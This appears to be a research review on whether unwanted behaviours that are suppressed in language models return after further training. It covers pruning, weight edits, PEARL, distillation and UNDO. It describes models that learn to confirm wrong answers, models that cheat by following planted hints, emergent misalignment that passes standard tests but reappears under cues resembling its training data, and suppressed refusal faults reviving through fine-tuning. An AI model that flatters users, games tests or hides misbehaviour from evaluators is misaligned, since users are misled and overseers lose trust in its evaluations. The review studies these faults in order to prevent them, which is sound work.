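A second experiment trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user suggested a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to confirm wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. This is closer to the problem a real developer would face, since the task is useful and no single example is bad.

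Filtering the gradient worked best here. If the task gradient is (3, 4) and the gradient on the good examples is (0, 2), the method removes the shared component and trains on (3, 0), which to a first approximation leaves performance on the good examples unchanged. Nadaf's gradient filter had no effect, but it took its directions from activations, whereas this method takes them from how the weights affect good behaviour. The comparison is only suggestive, because results varied widely between the six runs.

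The choice of good examples also limits the protection. Examples that corrected wrong claims about capital cities did little to stop the model from agreeing with wrong claims about divisors, and only examples about divisors did that reliably. The preservation sets used in pruning have the same weakness.

Some simpler options belong on the same plot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in seven runs where insecure code caused emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. Stopping there would have avoided most of the trade-off, but the developer needs a test that detects the misalignment in time. Harmless training beforehand is less dependable. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all four kinds tested reduced average misalignment in GPT-4.1, but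 in Qwen2.5-32B two datasets increased it when the later training was on risky financial advice. A developer can also wait and repair the model, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred harmless examples are enough to restore alignment. Blocking is therefore most useful when the developer wouldn't notice the fault.

That is also when its success is hardest to check. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pass the standard tests after a common safeguard, then misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. Some models trained on a mixture containing only 5 per cent insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their replies as Python strings. Orgad and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu, measured misalignment on general questions, so their tests could miss this kind of fault. It would be easy to ask the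 same questions in the style of the fine-tuning data as well.

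## Does the behaviour return after further training?

An edit can stop a behaviour by removing the ability behind it or by preventing that ability from affecting the output. Checking the model's answers alone can't distinguish these cases, but training it further can. A model that has lost the ability has to learn it again from the beginning, while a small change to the weights may be enough to restore the behaviour if the ability is still there.

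In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep an ability that its answers no longer reveal. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, each with 100 million weights. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster, so it had evidently kept much of its Korean. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

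An older experiment, reported in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found something similar in GPT-2. It identified feed-forward weights that promote toxic text, then trained the model by direct preference optimisation to avoid such text. The model became less toxic, but the toxic weights did not change. The rest of the model barely changed either, and every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original. Many tiny changes together led the model to bypass the toxic weights, which could still produce toxic text if activated.

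Facts can survive an edit in the same way. Retraining brought back many of the facts that edits guided by causal tracing were meant to replace. When Guo and colleagues trained probes on these models' activations, the probes could still identify athletes' original sports almost perfectly in the early layers.

### Retraining a pruned model

To test whether deleting weights had removed the ability to write harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful examples. Much of the ability returned, as measured by an automatic harmfulness score.

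But that score can overrate an answer that has the right layout and vocabulary but no usable detail. So the researchers had another model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. For this test they also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Unpruned models with the same fine-tuning had a median score of 9. The pruned models scored lower, with many more answers between 1 and 4. Some of their answers stopped before giving any useful information, and others changed the subject or rejected the request's premise.

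Thirty examples can't teach a model the specialist knowledge needed to answer a wide range of harmful requests, so most of what returned must have been there already. This supports the researchers' view that pruning disrupts how a model produces harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. The pruned models' lower scores show that the damage survived a very small attack. Someone with access to the weights could train on thousands of examples, and it is unclear how much of the damage would remain.

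A better choice of weights might remove more of the underlying ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) tried direct deletion because training tends to disable unwanted abilities instead of removing them. Deleting individual weights worked far better than deleting whole neurons, but training with backpropagation (the usual way of computing gradients) was better at finding where to intervene.

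### When nobody is trying to bring it back

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights to see whether weight edits survive fine-tuning that isn't meant to undo them. One edit strengthened a direction associated with short answers. They then trained all the weights further, either by supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or by reinforcement learning from human preferences. The table shows the average answer length, in tokens, when the prompt asked for a brief summary.

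| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 75 |

The edit survived reinforcement learning in every model. Reinforcement learning also shortened the unedited models' answers, but only to an average of 96 tokens, compared with 59 for the edited models. Supervised fine-tuning left the answers short in the Llama models but completely reversed the edit's effect in SOLAR. The researchers give no figures for supervised fine-tuning without the edit, so some of the brevity in the Llama models may come from the training data.

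A second edit suppressed the models' existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it is closer to the removal of a fault. Supervised fine-tuning reversed 69 per cent of its effect on average, and reinforcement learning reversed only 2 per cent. About one in a thousand of the supervised examples was a refusal. Glass and colleagues think these few examples explain the difference, although they didn't vary the proportion to check. If they are right, a customer could revive a suppressed fault by training the model on a large dataset that happens to contain a few examples of it. But models learn refusal very thoroughly, so other behaviours may not return as easily.

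The edit itself stayed almost intact even when the behaviour came back. If E is the weight change made by the edit and U is the change made by later training, the share of the edit that training reverses is

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. In the toy layer, the edit changed a weight from 3 to 0, so E = −3. If later training moves the weight up to 0.02, the reversal is 0.02 × 3 / 9, or about 0.7 per cent. Across all 20 of the training runs, it never exceeded 0.79 per cent.

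A behaviour can return while the edited weight stays at zero, because earlier layers can learn to supply the missing signal, just as they could bypass Nadaf's gradient filter. In the toy layer, raising the first input from 1 to 13 would bring the second output for an order to lie back to 13. Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the behaviour returned in their models, but their result means that checking the weights alone isn't enough to confirm that suppression has lasted.

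Repeating the edit may not help either. Glass and colleagues suspect that the recovered behaviour no longer depends on the original direction, though they haven't tested this. *Navigating by Old Maps* found that further training can also change which components matter, so an editor might have to repeat the whole search.

### Edited facts fade too

There is more evidence on edits that insert facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. In one case, AlphaEdit inserted 1,000 facts into Llama-2-7B with a success rate of 93 per cent. This fell to 50 per cent after training a LoRA add-on for common-sense questions, and to 24 per cent after fine-tuning all the weights. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate of the same kind of edit only from 99.3 to 99.0 per cent.

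Training only the unedited layers erased the effects of more edits than training every layer did. This is further evidence that later training can cancel an edit's effect without reversing the changes to the weights.

AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that ordinary inputs barely use, also produced edits that faded more than those of MEMIT, which has no such restriction. With 100 edits to Llama-2-7B, LoRA training cut AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite those little-used directions freely because doing so hardly affects the new training loss. If so, the restriction that limits an edit's side effects also makes the edit less durable. This is still a conjecture, but the effect is worth testing for when designing a selective edit.

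*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) found that fine-tuning makes models forget edited knowledge much more readily than knowledge from pretraining. If suppression works the same way, further training would weaken the edit more readily than the older misbehaviour. But a model that forgets an inserted fact doesn't necessarily go back to the old one, so these experiments are only a rough guide to whether suppressed misbehaviour would return.

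Even another edit can bring back what an earlier one removed. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that after an edit removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the right answer was 8.91. Two further edits, aimed at unrelated concepts, lowered the loss to 4.85, which made the right answer nearly 60 times more likely, although its probability was still below 1 per cent. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) also found the effect in image generators, where an edit meant to prevent unsafe pictures weakened as the model learned to draw in the style of a cartoon.

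### Suppressing the behaviour by training

He and colleagues tested how well suppression lasts when it comes from training instead of a weight edit. They built two model organisms with different kinds of fault.

The first model cheats on multiple-choice questions by following hints, which always point to a wrong answer. A hint might be a professor's supposed opinion, fake grading code, a line of metadata or a system note. The researchers taught the model to cheat with 2,000 examples, four fifths of which contained hints. To suppress the cheating, they used 1,000 other questions with hints, paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.

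The second model organism developed emergent misalignment after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. No particular cue sets off its misbehaviour, so the researchers couldn't write examples that targeted one and instead used 500 general questions with safe and helpful answers.

They compared several methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the good answers. Gradient ascent changes the weights to make bad answers less likely, while also training on some ordinary answers to limit the damage. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers' own method, PEARL, extends GRPO.

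Once a model has mostly stopped misbehaving, it rarely starts a bad answer, so it gets little practice at abandoning one. Later training may then bring the misbehaviour back by restoring only the first few words of a bad answer. To give the model practice at abandoning bad answers, the PEARL researchers save answers in which the model organism misbehaves, cut them off at random points, and have the model continue from there. They also include ordinary attempts that start from the question alone. They score only the continuation. In the cheating task, it gets 1 for the right answer and −1 for the answer in the hint.

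PEARL compares each continuation with others from the same starting point:

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose one of four continuations recovers and scores 1, while the other three score −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so A is about 1.7 for the recovery and −0.6 for each failure. Training then makes the recovery more likely and the failures less likely.

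The next table shows how often each model cheated straight after suppression, and its accuracy on questions with hints.

| Version | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Model organism | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
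| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent has the lowest cheating rate on Qwen3-4B, but only because the model can no longer answer questions that contain hints. GRPO failed on the same model when used alone, but worked after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The two together reduced cheating to 1.3 per cent, with 40.8 per cent accuracy on questions without hints, compared with 49.7 per cent for PEARL.

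### How long the training lasts

He and colleagues then trained the suppressed models on more examples of cheating or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Method | Before | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
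| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Further training on reasoning problems unrelated to hints roughly doubled the cheating rate, whichever method had suppressed it. The rates were still well below the original model's 26.1 per cent, so the training may partly have restored the model's ordinary tendency to trust hints rather than the fault the researchers had added.

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes outlasted PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate was about 7.5 per cent with either method after 500 bad examples, but after 2,000 it was lower with supervised fine-tuning, which He and colleagues think is because the supervised examples dealt directly with the hints. After the reasoning problems, the rates were similar, at 4.5 per cent for supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 for PEARL.

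PEARL had a much clearer advantage against emergent misalignment. The next table shows the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B after more training on insecure code. Both reinforcement learning methods started with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Version | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
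| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

All three suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than the model that never had the fault, so the methods did more than hide the fault. They may not have removed it, though, because training a model to give good answers could make it more resistant even if the mechanism behind the fault remains. PEARL's effect also lasted better than that of the BLOCK-EM penalty, which faded over longer training, but the two experiments used different models and data.

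Training on the reasoning problems didn't bring back emergent misalignment. After supervised fine-tuning, its rate fell from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent. How easily a fault returns by accident seems to depend on the fault as well as the method.

A low misalignment rate immediately after suppression did not reliably predict a low rate after further training. One variant of supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the same bad beginnings as PEARL, each followed by a ready-made correction. On a separate set of 48 prompts, this variant initially had the lowest misalignment rate, 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for PEARL. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, its rate rose to 12.5 per cent, while PEARL's rose to 2.0 per cent.

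Two features of the experiment could have favoured PEARL, and the researchers checked both. PEARL generates up to three times as many answers during training as GRPO does. When the researchers had GRPO generate the same number, it still ended with more misalignment after 18,000 examples (1.5 per cent, against 0.12 per cent for PEARL). The model that judged the results had also scored the answers during PEARL's training, but three other judges also rated PEARL the most durable.

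It isn't known whether targeted edits or suppression by training lasts longer, because no study seems to have tested both under one protocol. He and colleagues didn't include a targeted weight edit in their comparison, and Glass and colleagues didn't compare their edits with models trained to behave the same way. Guo and colleagues come closest, since they retrained models with edits in different places under the same conditions, but they worked on facts and made all the edits by fine-tuning. One could test this directly by pruning the two model organisms used for PEARL, matching the immediate suppression and the loss of ability as closely as possible, and then giving every model the same further training.

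### Starting again with a fresh model

If an ability survives in a model's old weights, a developer can replace the model through distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to match the predicted probabilities of another, the teacher. In the experiment with Korean, Lee and colleagues also trained a student with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. This student gave nearly the same answers as the bilingual model that had learned to copy the same teacher, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

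In practice, developers don't have a teacher model that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee and colleagues used three existing training methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled each result into a fresh student. The students relearned Korean more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. A student is trained to match its teacher's outputs, so it is unlikely to pick up an ability the teacher never shows.

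Training a fresh student is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and noise of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.21. A higher α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

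The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model that people use in practice. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lost general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining. A company that already distils its large models into smaller ones could suppress the unwanted ability first, at little extra cost.

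The student also inherits whatever the teacher still does. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation gave less protection when the teacher could still solve 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems than when it could solve 1.3 per cent. Lee and colleagues suppressed their teachers by training. A pruned model could also serve as a teacher, but the pruned Llama could still write some harmful answers, and a student might learn to write them too.
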